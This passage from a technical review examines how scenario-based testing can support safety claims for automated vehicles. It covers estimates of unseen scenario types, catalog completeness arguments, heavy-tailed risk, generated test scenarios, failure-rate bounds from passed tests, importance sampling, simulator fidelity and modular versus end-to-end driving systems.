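One example of a scenario type may not be enough to train or test a car for it. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) therefore extends the estimate from situations that never occurred to those with too few examples for reliable performance. In the example, the probability that the next scenario belongs to a type seen exactly once is also about 0.000368, so requiring at least two examples of every type would double the estimated gap.

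Software testers use the same method. *STADS* (2018) applies it to fuzzing, in which a program generates large numbers of inputs to try to make another program fail. If no error has appeared after n inputs, the Good–Turing estimate gives an upper bound on the probability that an error remains undiscovered among the inputs the fuzzer can generate. The bound does not cover inputs the fuzzer cannot generate, just as a sample from flat country does not cover the mountains.

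The estimate also has a margin of error. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026), which concerns kinds of failure rather than kinds of traffic, compares its own method with a standard bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

unseen probability ≤ f₁ / n + (1 + √2) × √(ln(4/δ) / n)

For a million scenarios and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the second term is about 0.005, so the bound in the example is 0.0054, almost 15 times the estimate. The paper's simulated evaluations each use 3,000 sessions with an AI system. At that size, the second term alone is 0.092, so this bound couldn't rule out a 9% chance of a new kind of failure even if no kind had occurred exactly once. Reducing the term to 0.0001 would take about 2.6 billion observations.

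### Arguing that the categories leave nothing out

Data can show that a scenario type exists, but not that every possible type has appeared. *Towards a Completeness Argumentation for Scenario Concepts* (Glasmacher, Weber and Eckstein, 2024) therefore combines data with reasoning. It treats completeness as a yes-or-no property of how a catalog divides up traffic for a particular use, and uses percentages only for coverage.

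The argument uses goal structuring notation, a diagram in which a main claim branches into smaller claims and finally into evidence. The main claim, that the set of scenario categories is complete, depends on claims about roads, weather, moving objects and other parts of the ODD. The argument must also show that these smaller claims together are enough to support the main one.

For each step, the researchers state the opposite as a counter-hypothesis and look for evidence that refutes it. A counter-hypothesis might be that some interaction between two road users fits no category. The evidence can come from knowledge about the system. For example, a radar cannot detect color, so a catalog for a radar-only system can leave color out. The evidence can also come from data, such as a curve showing that new recordings rarely add new types.

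Glasmacher and colleagues applied part of this argument to inD, a set of drone recordings with 13,499 trajectories from four intersections in German cities. Their basic categories describe how the car under test relates to one other road user, and combinations of these categories describe busier scenes. They found 59,253 basic scenarios, and each second of the recordings belonged to at least one.

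A catalog can achieve this result just by having broad categories, as de Gelder and colleagues showed with their two-category example. Glasmacher and colleagues guard against this by requiring a positive definition of each category. They allow a category such as "non-vehicle" only with proof that it is adequate for the system, because any unknown object could be placed in it without anyone noticing that the object was new.

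The result supports completeness only for the movements of road users at four intersections, and Glasmacher and colleagues say the data are far from complete for a realistic ODD. They also assumed a system that responds only to the paths of moving objects, and excluded effects on perception. An end-to-end driving model does not meet that assumption, because it responds to camera images. Even a sound completeness argument can stop being valid, for example when a new type of road user appears, so the researchers recommend checking the catalog regularly.

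### The heavy-tail argument

Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on self-driving car safety, argues in *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018) that adding scenarios to a catalog may hardly make a car safer. He imagines a car that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average. Its developers test it for a billion miles and fix every problem they find. How much safer the car becomes depends on how many kinds of surprise there are.

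| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Average distance between surprises of one kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Surprises during the test | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Share of kinds seen | nearly all | about 1% |
| Average distance between surprises after the fixes | very long, if all fixes work | 1.01 million miles |

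If there are 100,000 kinds of rare events, a billion miles of testing and a thousand repairs make the car only 1% better. The distribution of these events has a heavy tail, so events too rare to matter individually add up to a large share of the risk.

The argument applies directly to growing a catalog. Under ISO 21448, a standard for hazards caused by a system's limitations rather than by faults, developers repeatedly look for events that trigger unsafe behavior, fix the problem and add the scenario to the catalog. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) points out that a heavy tail could make it too expensive to find enough of the unknown hazards. Developers might then deal with every hazard they know about and still lack grounds for high confidence.

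Some of the surprises may involve only familiar things. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman compares two scenes with a person, a pole and a stop sign. In one, a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a fixed sign, and the car should stop and then drive on. In the other, a construction worker is holding the sign, and the car should wait until the worker turns it to "slow". A catalog could include people, poles and stop signs without distinguishing these two scenes.

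Whether traffic has such a heavy tail is an empirical question, and Koopman's 2018 slides put a question mark after the term. The Good–Turing estimate suggests a way to find out. If there were 100 kinds of surprise, almost none would occur exactly once in the billion-mile test, but if there were 100,000, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would be the only one of their kind, and the next surprise would almost certainly be new. Developers could tell these cases apart by recording and classifying their surprises, but the result would depend on how finely they classified them, because any two incidents become different kinds if they are described in enough detail.

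A car may also handle a situation that its developers never listed. If it brakes for any large object in its lane, the developers don't need separate scenarios for a sofa, a ladder and a kangaroo. This reduces the number of kinds of situation that matter, but only if the car treats all such objects alike. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman expects some benefit from generalizing recorded events into classes of unusual situations, and adds that cars will need to detect surprises to remain safe.

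Another objection is that many failures do not come from the tail. Tech Brew (2026) reports that robotaxis have had trouble in fairly common situations, such as driving near school buses. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman defines an edge case as anything missing or under-represented in the training data, however common on the road. By this definition, every driving mistake not caused by an equipment defect involves an edge case. Failures near school buses therefore cannot count against the theory, but they also don't support the claim that failures come from rare situations. Ordinary driving soon reveals a common situation that is missing from the training data, but may never reveal a rare one.

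Koopman asks whether developers can find enough edge cases, not necessarily all of them, to make the remaining risk acceptable, and thinks this is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all. Robotaxis contact remote assistants for help in confusing situations, which Koopman takes as evidence that the industry has already stopped trying to cover every case in advance. That conclusion is only partly justified, since a company might use remote assistants for a small number of known difficulties.

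### What catalogs leave out

Many catalogs start from crash records or expert experience. Glasmacher and colleagues object that the assumptions and reasoning behind such catalogs are rarely stated, which makes their completeness difficult to check. Crash records also show where human drivers fail, so they would contain few situations that people handle easily but a computer does not. According to Koopman's 2018 slides, tests on closed courses and in simulation are also limited, because they include only what someone has thought of.

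Traffic also differs from place to place. Hauer and colleagues note that drivers on German motorways must keep to the right lane when possible, while drivers in the United States need not. Bicycles often have their own lanes in European city centers but mix with cars in India. Some differences are very local. Koopman's examples include the "Pittsburgh left", a turning custom, and the chairs residents use to reserve parking spaces. A catalog that is complete for one city may therefore be incomplete for another, even if both cities fit the same written ODD description.

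The hardest omissions to anticipate are triggers that affect machine perception but seem unremarkable to people. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data contained neither rain nor construction zones. The 2018 slides also show a system missing a person beside a light pole and a cyclist in front of a dark vehicle. Koopman, Kane and Black mention a light haze that makes perception fail. An expert listing dangerous traffic situations would have little reason to include any of these.

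*Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) describes an earlier attempt to find such triggers systematically. The method links conditions to perception failures in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which factors influence which others. Experts draw the diagram and data supply the probabilities, so the method omits any factor that no expert has thought of. The paper also points out that a scene may be rare in the data by chance, so rarity alone doesn't show that developers lack knowledge about it.

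### How companies decide that they have enough

*In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine specialists who develop or test automated driving systems at nine companies in Sweden, China, Germany, Britain, Japan and Belgium. Six of the companies have more than 10,000 employees. Each interview lasted about an hour and covered testing practices, acceptance criteria and difficulties. The researchers then sorted the answers into themes that they had not fixed in advance.

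The companies take scenarios from regulations, expert knowledge, recorded traffic and scenario generators. Several interviewees said that rare situations are hard to anticipate and that they cannot tell when coverage is sufficient. They combine requirements, performance and coverage measures, and engineering judgment to decide when to stop. Two described a saturation criterion, in which a company checks whether it has collected enough driving data and whether the car still behaves as expected as the mileage grows. One of them added that it is hard to say how much road data is enough. Two others said that time and resources also influence how much they test.

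Interviewees described ways to enlarge a catalog, such as adding new road data and using AI to generate combinations. None reported an established method for deciding when coverage or scenario realism is sufficient.

Song and colleagues interviewed only nine people, seven of whom came through the researchers' existing contacts, and did not inspect the companies' test records. The interviews therefore can't show that no company has such a method. However, some participants had a decade of experience at large manufacturers and would probably have known of a method in general use.

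### Whether generated scenarios fill the gaps

Developers can generate rare scenarios instead of waiting for them to occur. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) reviews several techniques for doing this. Random sampling produces many scenarios but does not aim for unusual ones. Evolutionary search changes scenarios at random and keeps those that cause the most trouble, but it takes extensive configuration. Reinforcement learning trains a program to create difficult situations, but it needs a lot of training and a carefully designed reward.

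These searches vary only parameters that someone has already defined. If those include the speed and gap of a cut-in but not haze, the search can find the worst cut-in in clear air but won't test any in haze. The results also depend on the system under test. Hauer and colleagues describe a lane change in which one version of a car gets too close to another vehicle. A more cautious version might not change lanes at all in the same scenario, so developers would have to search again after such an update.

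Language models can suggest scenarios that nobody has put into a parameter list. Hodge and colleagues built a system that runs on a laptop and generates test scenarios for autonomous robots. One language model takes the robot's requirements and a description of its surroundings and writes a scenario as structured text. A second model critiques the scenario so that the first can improve it, and a simulator runs the result. The system then generates either variations on a scenario that caused problems or a new one. It found more edge cases and hazards than the other generation techniques the researchers tried. This shows that a language model can search more productively, but how much remains undiscovered is unknown because no one has a full list of edge cases.

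A learned world model is a neural network that generates the surroundings of the car under test by predicting what happens next, including how other road users respond to the car. It can produce many rare events, but some will result from errors in the generated world.

*WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method of accounting for these errors. It distinguishes the conditions that testers requested, the conditions that occurred in the simulation, and the part of those that counts as valid evidence. If a tester requests a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night and receives a daytime scene containing only vehicles, counting requests would overstate coverage. Even a scene that matches the request is not valid evidence if the car stopped because a road in the simulated map was disconnected.

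Cui and colleagues examined 1,219 events from TeraSim, a generative traffic simulator. They classified 230 as genuine failures of the driving system, 299 as genuine dangerous situations, and the remaining 690 (57%) as artifacts. They then selected 100 events by several rules and compared the results.

| Rule for selecting 100 events | Coverage | Genuine failures | Artifacts or invalid cases |
|---|---|---|---|
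| At random | 23.6% | 15 | 55 |
| Highest coverage | 24.3% | 17 | 58 |
| Highest risk | 9.2% | 100 | 0 |
| WM-Cov | 22.9% | 99 | 0 |

Selecting for coverage gave almost the same result as selecting at random, and more than half of the selected events were useless as evidence. An artifact can fill an empty bin as well as a real scenario can, so both raise a coverage score equally. Selecting for risk avoided artifacts, but the selected events came from a narrow part of the scenario space. WM-Cov combines coverage, risk and realism in one score and subtracts points for redundancy and likely artifacts.

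Its perfect record on artifacts is less impressive because the score already uses an estimate of artifact risk. The researchers also assigned the labels themselves. When they checked a sample of 141 events, the artifact labels all matched, but exact agreement across all categories was only 41%, mainly because of disagreements about duplicates. All 230 genuine failures were collisions with a pedestrian or a vehicle, so 99 failures may not represent 99 different problems.

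A second experiment tested two end-to-end driving models, UniAD and VAD, in DriveArena, a simulator in which a world model generates the camera images. Cui and colleagues requested 360 runs under six descriptions, including fog at dawn with cyclists and rain at night. Only 304 runs were fully completed: 174 of 180 at 5 seconds and 130 of 180 at 7.5 seconds. UniAD did not respond to any of the 15 requests in one group. The experiment did not separately check whether the images matched the requested conditions, so the completed runs do not establish coverage of fog or rain.

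More realistic simulators could reduce artifacts, but generated scenarios have no natural frequency. The Good–Turing estimate requires a random sample of real traffic, so generated scenes, however many there are, can't be used to estimate how often real traffic will produce a scenario missing from the catalog. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* adds that a test set for a learned system must be representative as well as complete, with ordinary and critical situations in their real proportions. Adding many generated edge cases changes those proportions.

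Developers can still check whether generation has improved a catalog. They can record new traffic from the ODD, without using it to build the catalog, and count the recorded scenarios that match no entry. If adding the generated scenarios does not lower that count, the catalog is no more complete with respect to that traffic.

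## From passed tests to a failure rate

Even if a catalog is complete and a car passes every test in it, the developers don't know how often the car would fail in use. To work that out, they need to know how often each type of scenario occurs and run enough tests of each type to put an upper bound on the car's failure rate in it.

### The probability of failure per scenario

Zhao and colleagues propose estimating the probability of failure per scenario, which is the chance that the system fails in a scenario drawn at random from the operational profile. If p(x) is the probability of concrete scenario x in real use, then

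θ = Σ I(x) p(x), over all concrete scenarios x

I(x) is 1 if the system fails in scenario x and 0 if it doesn't, so θ is the total probability of the scenarios in which it fails. For continuous parameters such as speed, the sum becomes an integral.

A failure can be any event that matters to the assessor, such as a crash or a near-miss, and it helps to record which kind occurred. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) gives the example of a safety monitor that either lets a car continue or intervenes. The monitor makes 50,000 decisions with four errors: two needless interventions and two missed dangers. A log that recorded only the number of errors would look the same if all four had been missed dangers. The paper shows that such coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor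 tries to use them cautiously.

To connect θ with a catalog, divide all scenarios into n classes, one for each logical scenario. Let pᵢ be the share of real scenarios that belong to class i, and θᵢ the share of those in which the system fails. Class i then contributes pᵢθᵢ to the total, so

θ = p₁θ₁ + p₂θ₂ + … + pₙθₙ

The table gives an invented example with three classes. The car is the same in both places.

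| Class | Failure rate in the class | Share of scenarios on motorways | Share of scenarios in a city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following another vehicle | 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 85% |
| Cut-in | 1 in 1,000 | 9.9% | 10% |
| Pedestrian stepping into the road | 1 in 50 | 0.1% | 5% |
| All scenarios | | 1 in 7,800 | 1 in 900 |

The car fails almost nine times as often in the city, although nothing about the car has changed.

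A count of covered classes doesn't include the shares or the failure rates. It shows only that each class had at least one test, and one passed test is weak evidence. A car that fails in half the scenarios of a class has an even chance of passing a single test drawn at random from it. At 95% confidence, one pass rules out only failure rates above 95%. This is why Zhao and colleagues say the remaining risk is unknown even at 100% coverage.

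ISO 21448 requires the remaining risk to be sufficiently small. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) points out that the standard lists 16 methods for evaluating this risk but gives no way to determine the number and probability of hazardous scenarios.

Weissensteiner and Stettinger nevertheless propose coverage as a criterion for accepting risk. They argue that nobody knows a car's actual failure probability before it enters service, so the decision to deploy it needs a measure available earlier. Their probability-weighted coverage accounts for the shares but doesn't estimate the failure rates, because one test represents a whole section of a parameter's range. Narrower sections make it more plausible that the car behaves the same way throughout each one, but they don't prove it.

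### A thousand classes with a hundred tests each

Passed tests can give an upper bound on θ. If class i receives nᵢ independent tests, the chance that the car passes all the tests in every class is

(1 − θ₁)^n₁ × (1 − θ₂)^n₂ × … ≤ e^−(n₁θ₁ + n₂θ₂ + …)

The sum in the exponent is the average number of failures that such a set of tests would produce. If this average is greater than ln 20 (about 3), the chance of seeing no failure is below 5%. A perfect record therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, any car that would average more than three failures in these tests.

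The overall failure rate is highest if all the failures that remain possible lie in the class with the largest share of real scenarios per test. This gives a formula that Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, derived for software that shuts down nuclear reactors:

θ ≤ 3 × the largest value of pᵢ / nᵢ

For example, a car might pass 100 tests in each of a catalog's 1,000 classes. If every class makes up 0.1% of real scenarios, the tests match the operational profile. The ratio of a class's share to its number of tests is then 0.001 / 100 for every class, and the bound on the failure rate is 3 in 100,000. Developers would get the same bound from 100,000 passed scenarios drawn at random from traffic.

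If the developers know nothing about the shares, they must allow for one class making up all of the car's driving. Only the 100 tests in that class would then count, and the bound would be 3 in 100. Partial knowledge of the shares gives a bound in between. The last column of the table applies each bound to a fleet of 1,000 cars that each meet 100 scenarios a day.

| Largest share that any class could have | Upper bound on θ | Failures per day at the upper bound |
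|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 in 100,000 | 3 |
| 1% | 3 in 10,000 | 30 |
| 10% | 3 in 1,000 | 300 |
| 100% | 3 in 100 | 3,000 |

These are upper bounds, and the car may be much safer. The last row is an extreme case, since nobody expects all driving to fall into one of a thousand classes, but very uneven shares are normal. In the German motorway recordings that de Gelder and colleagues used, following a vehicle at steady speed accounted for about half of all scenarios. If one of the thousand classes had a share that large, its 100 tests would support a bound of only 1.5 in 100. Lowering the bound to 3 in 100,000 again would take 50,000 tests of that class.

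A rare class can also weaken the bound if it is more common than expected. In an example from Bishop and Povyakalo, 3,000 passed tests are distributed across five classes according to the expected profile, which gives a bound of about 1 in 1,000. One class has an expected share of 0.2% and receives six tests. If its real share is 10.2%, the bound rises to 4 in 100, 40 times as high. Another 300 tests in that class would limit the worst case to 2.2 in 1,000. With 300 extra tests in all five classes, the original bound would hold as long as no share exceeded its expected value by more than 10 percentage points.

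The formula assumes that the tests within each class are a random sample of how the class occurs in traffic. Scenario testers often choose difficult cases instead, such as the shortest gap at which a careful driver could still avoid a collision. Passing these may be stronger evidence about short gaps than the formula implies, but it is little evidence about driving in low sun or haze. The tests must also be independent. If a simulator always produces the same result from the same starting values, running one concrete scenario 100 times counts as one test.

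The bound also leaves out situations that belong to no class. If u is their probability, the safest assumption is that the car fails in all of them, so

θ ≤ 3 × the largest value of pᵢ / nᵢ + u

Developers can use the Good–Turing estimate for u. In the previous section's example it was 368 in a million, which would raise the bound for the thousand classes from 3 in 100,000 to about 40 in 100,000, or 1 in 2,500. Running 100 times as many tests would lower the bound only to about 1 in 2,700, because more tests of known classes do not reduce u. The car would probably handle some of the unfamiliar situations, but the developers have no test results showing how many. They must also allow for error in the estimate of u. If they use a 95% upper bound on u instead of the estimate, the combined bound holds with at least 90% confidence.

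### Where the shares come from

Op den Camp and de Gelder suggest using data that vehicles upload continuously while driving to estimate how often scenarios occur. These data include uneventful driving as well as incidents, so developers can calculate a rate. A collection of crashes or near-misses shows what can happen, but developers can't calculate a rate from it because it leaves out the uneventful driving.

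However, the shares depend partly on the car. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of ice falling from a truck onto the car behind. A car meets this hazard more often if it tends to take motorways or if its automated mode works only in traffic jams. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a car can meet fewer cut-ins by staying out of other drivers' blind spots. Frequencies recorded from human drivers may therefore be wrong for an automated car, and an update to its driving style could change how often it meets each scenario.

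This affects an example calculation in ISO 21448, which uses an acceptable rate of harm to work out how often the car may behave dangerously. Suppose needless emergency braking may cause at most one rear-end crash per 10 million km. If another vehicle is close behind in one in ten of these braking events, and its driver fails to avoid a crash in one in ten of those cases, the car may brake needlessly at most once per 100,000 km. Demonstrating this at 95% confidence takes about 300,000 km without needless emergency braking. If the developers counted only crashes, they would need about 30 million km without a crash.

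The saving depends on the two probabilities of one in ten, which the standard's example treats as known from field data. Putze and colleagues object that such probabilities depend on the system and need their own validation, since a car that brakes needlessly mainly in dense traffic would more often have a vehicle close behind when it does. They also criticize the example for considering only one route to harm. Their own formula adds up the probabilities of all identified routes, but it is valid only if harm never occurs in any other way, so it needs a complete catalog too.

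*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* reviews scenario-based testing and other ways to reduce the road driving needed to quantify the remaining risk. It finds that every approach has missing steps or other substantial weaknesses, and that none can fully replace road testing.

### Whether testing by class finds more failures

Dividing tests among classes might still make a car safer, even without a known failure rate, if it exposed more faults for the developers to repair. *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) compared two ways of testing software: partition testing, which takes some tests from every class of inputs, and random testing, which ignores the classes. Partition testing had only a small advantage.

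In their simplest model, all classes are equally common and one contains all the failures, which favors partition testing. Suppose there are 50 classes and the program fails on 1% of all inputs, and therefore on half the inputs in the faulty class. One test in each class has a 50% chance of exposing a failure, while 50 random tests have a 39% chance. If the program fails on only 0.01% of all inputs, the chances fall to 0.500% and 0.499%. The advantage almost disappears for a reliable program because one test in the faulty class will probably miss the few failures there.

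Hamlet and Taylor extended a more realistic model from earlier research, varying the number of classes, their failure rates and the number of tests. Random testing was always at least 80% as effective as partition testing. In the case from the earlier research, 32 random tests did as well as 25 partition tests. Partition testing gained a clear advantage only when more tests were placed where failures were likely. Hamlet and Taylor therefore recommend concentrating on suspicious parts of a program, such as code that changed late in the design or that makes its designer uneasy. They also say partition testing is the only way to look for catastrophic failures that are too rare to appear in random tests.

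They are more critical of basing confidence on passed tests. Passing one test in each of 100 classes supports only the claim that the program fails in fewer than about one in 25 runs.

Finding more failures also doesn't always make a system safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of normal operation. Repairing such faults changes θ very little. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) therefore compares testing methods by how often the software would fail after developers repaired everything the tests exposed.

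One of their examples has 20 classes, each with one failure region that a single repair would remove. The largest region contains 1 in 1,000 of the inputs that occur in real use, and the other 19 contain 1 in 10,000 each. Each test in the largest region's class has a 5% chance of exposing that region. For each of the other regions, the chance per test in its class is 1 in 100,000. The table shows the expected probability of failure after repairs.

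| Tests | Random testing | Testing by class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0029 | 0.0029 |
| 400 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 1,318 | 0.0019 | 0.0019 |
| 10,000 | 0.0007 | 0.0019 |

Testing by class is better at first because it soon finds the largest region. After that, it almost never finds another, while random testing continues to find the smaller ones. The better method therefore depends on how many tests the developers can run. Frankl and colleagues also describe a "debugger's nightmare", in which testers keep finding and fixing failures that rarely occur in use but miss a common one.

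### Failure regions in one class or in all of them

Zhao and colleagues adapt this model to automated driving. They consider a car with a single failure region that has probability q in real traffic, and assume that a repair removes the whole region without creating a new one. After t random tests and any repair, the expected probability of failure per scenario is

q(1 − q)ᵗ

because (1 − q)ᵗ is the chance that every test misses the region.

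If the region lies within one class, the comparison depends on how common that class is. The table compares 100 tests in each of the thousand classes with 100,000 random tests, assuming the car fails in 1% of the scenarios in one class.

| Share of real scenarios in the faulty class | Initial probability of failure per scenario | Chance that random tests expose the fault | Chance that tests by class expose it |
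|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 1 in 10 million | 1% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 | 63% | 63% |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | nearly 100% | 63% |

Testing by class is much better at finding a fault in a rare class, but the fault in the common class causes 10,000 times as many failures, and testing by class has a 37% chance of missing it. Since θ counts all failures equally, the rare fault may still deserve the effort if its consequences are severe.

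If the region is spread evenly over all classes, the class boundaries do not help testers find it. Let d be the chance that a single scenario test exposes the fault. The expected probability of failure after t tests is q(1 − d)ᵗ, so scenario testing is better only if d is greater than q, meaning that the tests contain the trigger more often than real traffic does.

A learned perception fault will often resemble this case. Zhao and colleagues give misperception as their example of a failure that can occur in many logical scenarios. The early perception system that had trouble with people in yellow clothing could have missed them at a crossing, beside a bus or in roadworks. Suppose such a fault causes a failure in 1 of 10,000 real scenarios. About 30,000 random tests would have a 95% chance of exposing it. If testers vary the clothing so that 1 test in 100 exposes the fault, about 300 tests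 give the same chance. If everyone in the simulator wears gray, the tests can't expose the fault, even if they cover every maneuver.

Some learned faults do not have this form. For example, a car that misjudges gaps only when turning across oncoming traffic has a fault confined to a few classes. The assumption of perfect repair is also doubtful for a neural network, because retraining it on one kind of scenario can change its behavior in others.

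Liu and colleagues argue that testing should include ordinary driving as well as rare cases because end-to-end models can fail unpredictably in both. They cite a study in which over 90% of automated-car crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behavior beforehand. A class contributes pᵢθᵢ to the overall failure rate, so a very common class can cause most of the crashes even if its own failure rate is low. Since most driving is ordinary, the study doesn't show that an ordinary scenario is more dangerous than a rare one.

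### Importance sampling

Importance sampling lets developers test dangerous scenarios more often than they occur in traffic and still estimate the real failure rate. They weight each failure by the scenario's probability in traffic divided by its probability in the tests, then average over all the tests. Suppose cut-ins with a very short gap make up 1 in 10,000 real scenarios but half of 1,000 tests. Each failure in such a cut-in has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. If the car fails in 20 of these cut-ins and in no other test, the estimated failure rate is 20 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or 4 in a million. At that rate, random sampling from traffic would take 250,000 scenarios on average to produce one failure.

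Liu and colleagues apply this method to whole traffic environments. They build a simulation in which the surrounding vehicles normally behave as in recorded traffic, then make dangerous maneuvers more frequent and weight the results to correct for the increase. This gives an estimated crash rate for the ODD. They describe the estimate as unbiased, but this depends on the simulated traffic having the right maneuver frequencies before the increase. An error in the assumed frequency of short-gap cut-ins, for example, would carry over into the estimated crash rate.

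*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that two related methods found rare failures in a commercial automated truck where ordinary random testing found none. When a scenario has many parameters, estimating a reliable failure rate is harder than finding failures, because a few tests can receive very large weights and dominate the estimate. In *From Research to Practice* (2026), practitioners say they already use similar techniques to estimate the probability of rare failures, but name the large number of scenario parameters as a key limitation.

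### How much a simulated failure rate can show

Most of these tests take place in simulation, so developers also need to know how closely a simulated failure rate matches the real one. A simulator can look realistic and still give the wrong rate. Zhao and colleagues propose a measure called risk estimation fidelity. A simulator meets it if, with confidence of at least 1 − α, the failure rate estimated from simulation is within ε of the rate estimated from the road. Developers choose ε and α in advance.

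The two estimates differ because of sampling error in the simulation, sampling error in the road data, and bias in the simulator. More tests reduce the sampling error, while reducing the bias requires a better simulator.

In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a car has 17 near-misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The developers want 95% confidence that the two rates differ by no more than 2 percentage points. The observed difference is 1.15 points, with a standard error of about 0.88 points. Using a normal distribution, the probability that the difference is within the limit is 83%, which is below 95%, so the simulator fails.

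The developers then run more simulations, which gives 102 near-misses in 4,000 scenarios and raises the probability to 91%. This is still too low, so they improve the simulator. The new version produces 58 near-misses in 2,000 scenarios, a rate of 2.9%, and the probability rises to just above 95%. They certify the simulator, then run it on 50,000 scenarios and record 1,415 near-misses.

| Step | Lower limit | Upper limit | Confidence |
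|---|---|---|---|
| Near-miss rate in the simulator | 2.685% | 2.975% | 95% |
| Near-miss rate on the road, after allowing for 2 points of simulator error | 0.685% | 4.975% | 90% |

The confidence falls to 90% because the simulated interval and the limit on simulator error each have a 5% chance of being wrong. The developers can claim that the car has a near-miss in about 0.7% to 5% of real scenarios. Running more simulations would not justify claiming the simulator's narrow interval for real scenarios.

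With the same normal approximation, the 500 road scenarios alone give a 90% confidence interval of 2.1% to 4.7%, which lies just inside the certified interval. In this example, certifying the simulator and running 50,000 more scenarios therefore did not improve the estimate of the real near-miss rate. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the certified interval may be tighter than the road interval on only one side, and suggest using a smaller ε or more simulated data.

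More simulated data would barely narrow the interval, since almost all of its width comes from the allowance of 2 points on each side. A smaller ε requires more road data. To certify agreement within 0.2 points at a near-miss rate of 3.4%, developers would need more than 31,000 road scenarios, even if the simulator had no bias and negligible sampling error.

The procedure also lets developers repeat the check after adding data or changing the simulator. Each repeat makes it more likely that an inaccurate simulator will pass by chance, and the calculation does not correct for this. A final check on new road data would reduce the problem.

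Crashes are harder to assess than near-misses. If neither the road tests nor the simulations produce a crash, the estimated rates agree, but this agreement is almost no evidence about the simulator. Zhao and colleagues note that their normal approximation fails for such rare events. They also point out that two similar rates may come from different failures. A simulator's near-misses could all occur in cut-ins while the real car's involve pedestrians, so fixing the simulated failures would not fix the real ones. A real hazard missing from the simulator can be catastrophic, while a simulated failure that never occurs on the road may only waste effort.

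## What changes when driving is learned end to end

The statistical bounds in the previous section do not depend on how the driving software works, so they apply to a learned model as well as to hand-written rules. But they require many random tests. Developers can claim more from fewer tests if they understand enough of the mechanism to explain why a pass at one gap implies a pass at a similar gap (premise 2), or why an old result still applies to a new version (premise 5). Both premises are harder to justify for an end-to-end model.

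### When one test can represent others

Testing a few members of a scenario class is enough only if the details the class leaves out, such as the color of the other car in a cut-in, don't affect the result. Experts start by believing that the members are equivalent, which Cheng and Yan (2021) call "believed equivalence" in *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement*. The experts may have to split the class when a new test contradicts that belief.

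In a modular system, the experts have reasons for their belief. Suppose the perception module gives the planner a list of objects with their types, positions and speeds, and the planner brakes when the time to collision falls below three seconds. In the cut-in from the first section, the car closes on the other vehicle at 8.3 meters per second, so the planner brakes at a gap of 25 meters. Two cars that differ only in color produce the same list entry, so the planner brakes the same way for both. Engineers can read the threshold in the code and test just above and below it. Color, haze and low sun matter only if they change the list, so engineers can test their effects on the perception module against a requirement such as detecting every vehicle within 100 meters.

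A modular design can still fail unpredictably, because its perception module is often a neural network. But the design confines this problem to a component whose output engineers can compare with the true positions of objects.

Rules can also be wrong, but their errors may be consistent. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) tested seven driving agents in the CARLA simulator, changing one measured factor at a time. In one set of scenarios, a vending machine blocked varying amounts of the lane but always left room to pass. A rule-based agent hit it in every run, so any one of them would have exposed the fault.

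### What testing functions separately saves

Amersbach and Winner estimated how many tests developers can save by using module boundaries. Their method, functional decomposition, divides driving into layers such as detection, classification, prediction, planning and execution, and tests each layer against its own criteria. The table gives their estimates for nine motorway scenarios.

| Coverage required | Tests of the whole system | Tests of separate layers | Reduction |
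|---|---|---|---|
| Every combination of 3 parameters | 6.8 million | 50,000 | about 130 times |
| Every combination of 10 parameters | 670 trillion | 31 trillion | about 20 times |

This wide range of coverage was considered because nobody had measured how many conditions must coincide to make an automated car fail. In the other fields examined, the number was at most six. The parameters and step sizes were also chosen by judgment.

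In the earlier example with ten parameters and eight bins each, suppose five parameters describe visual conditions and affect only perception, and the other five describe movement and affect only planning. Testing every combination takes 8⁵ + 8⁵ = 65,536 tests if the modules are tested separately, compared with 8¹⁰ = 1,073,741,824 tests of the whole car.

This advantage can disappear at lower coverage. Covering every three-way combination of conditions takes 512 tests of the whole car, but it also takes 512 tests of each of the two modules, or 1,024 in total. Separate testing then needs fewer tests only if fewer conditions must coincide to make a simple module fail. If two are enough, each module needs 64 tests, for a total of 128. Amersbach and Winner assume such a reduction for simpler layers. They also save tests by checking perception once for a group of similar scenarios, so testers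 needn't repeat every position of the sun for every maneuver.

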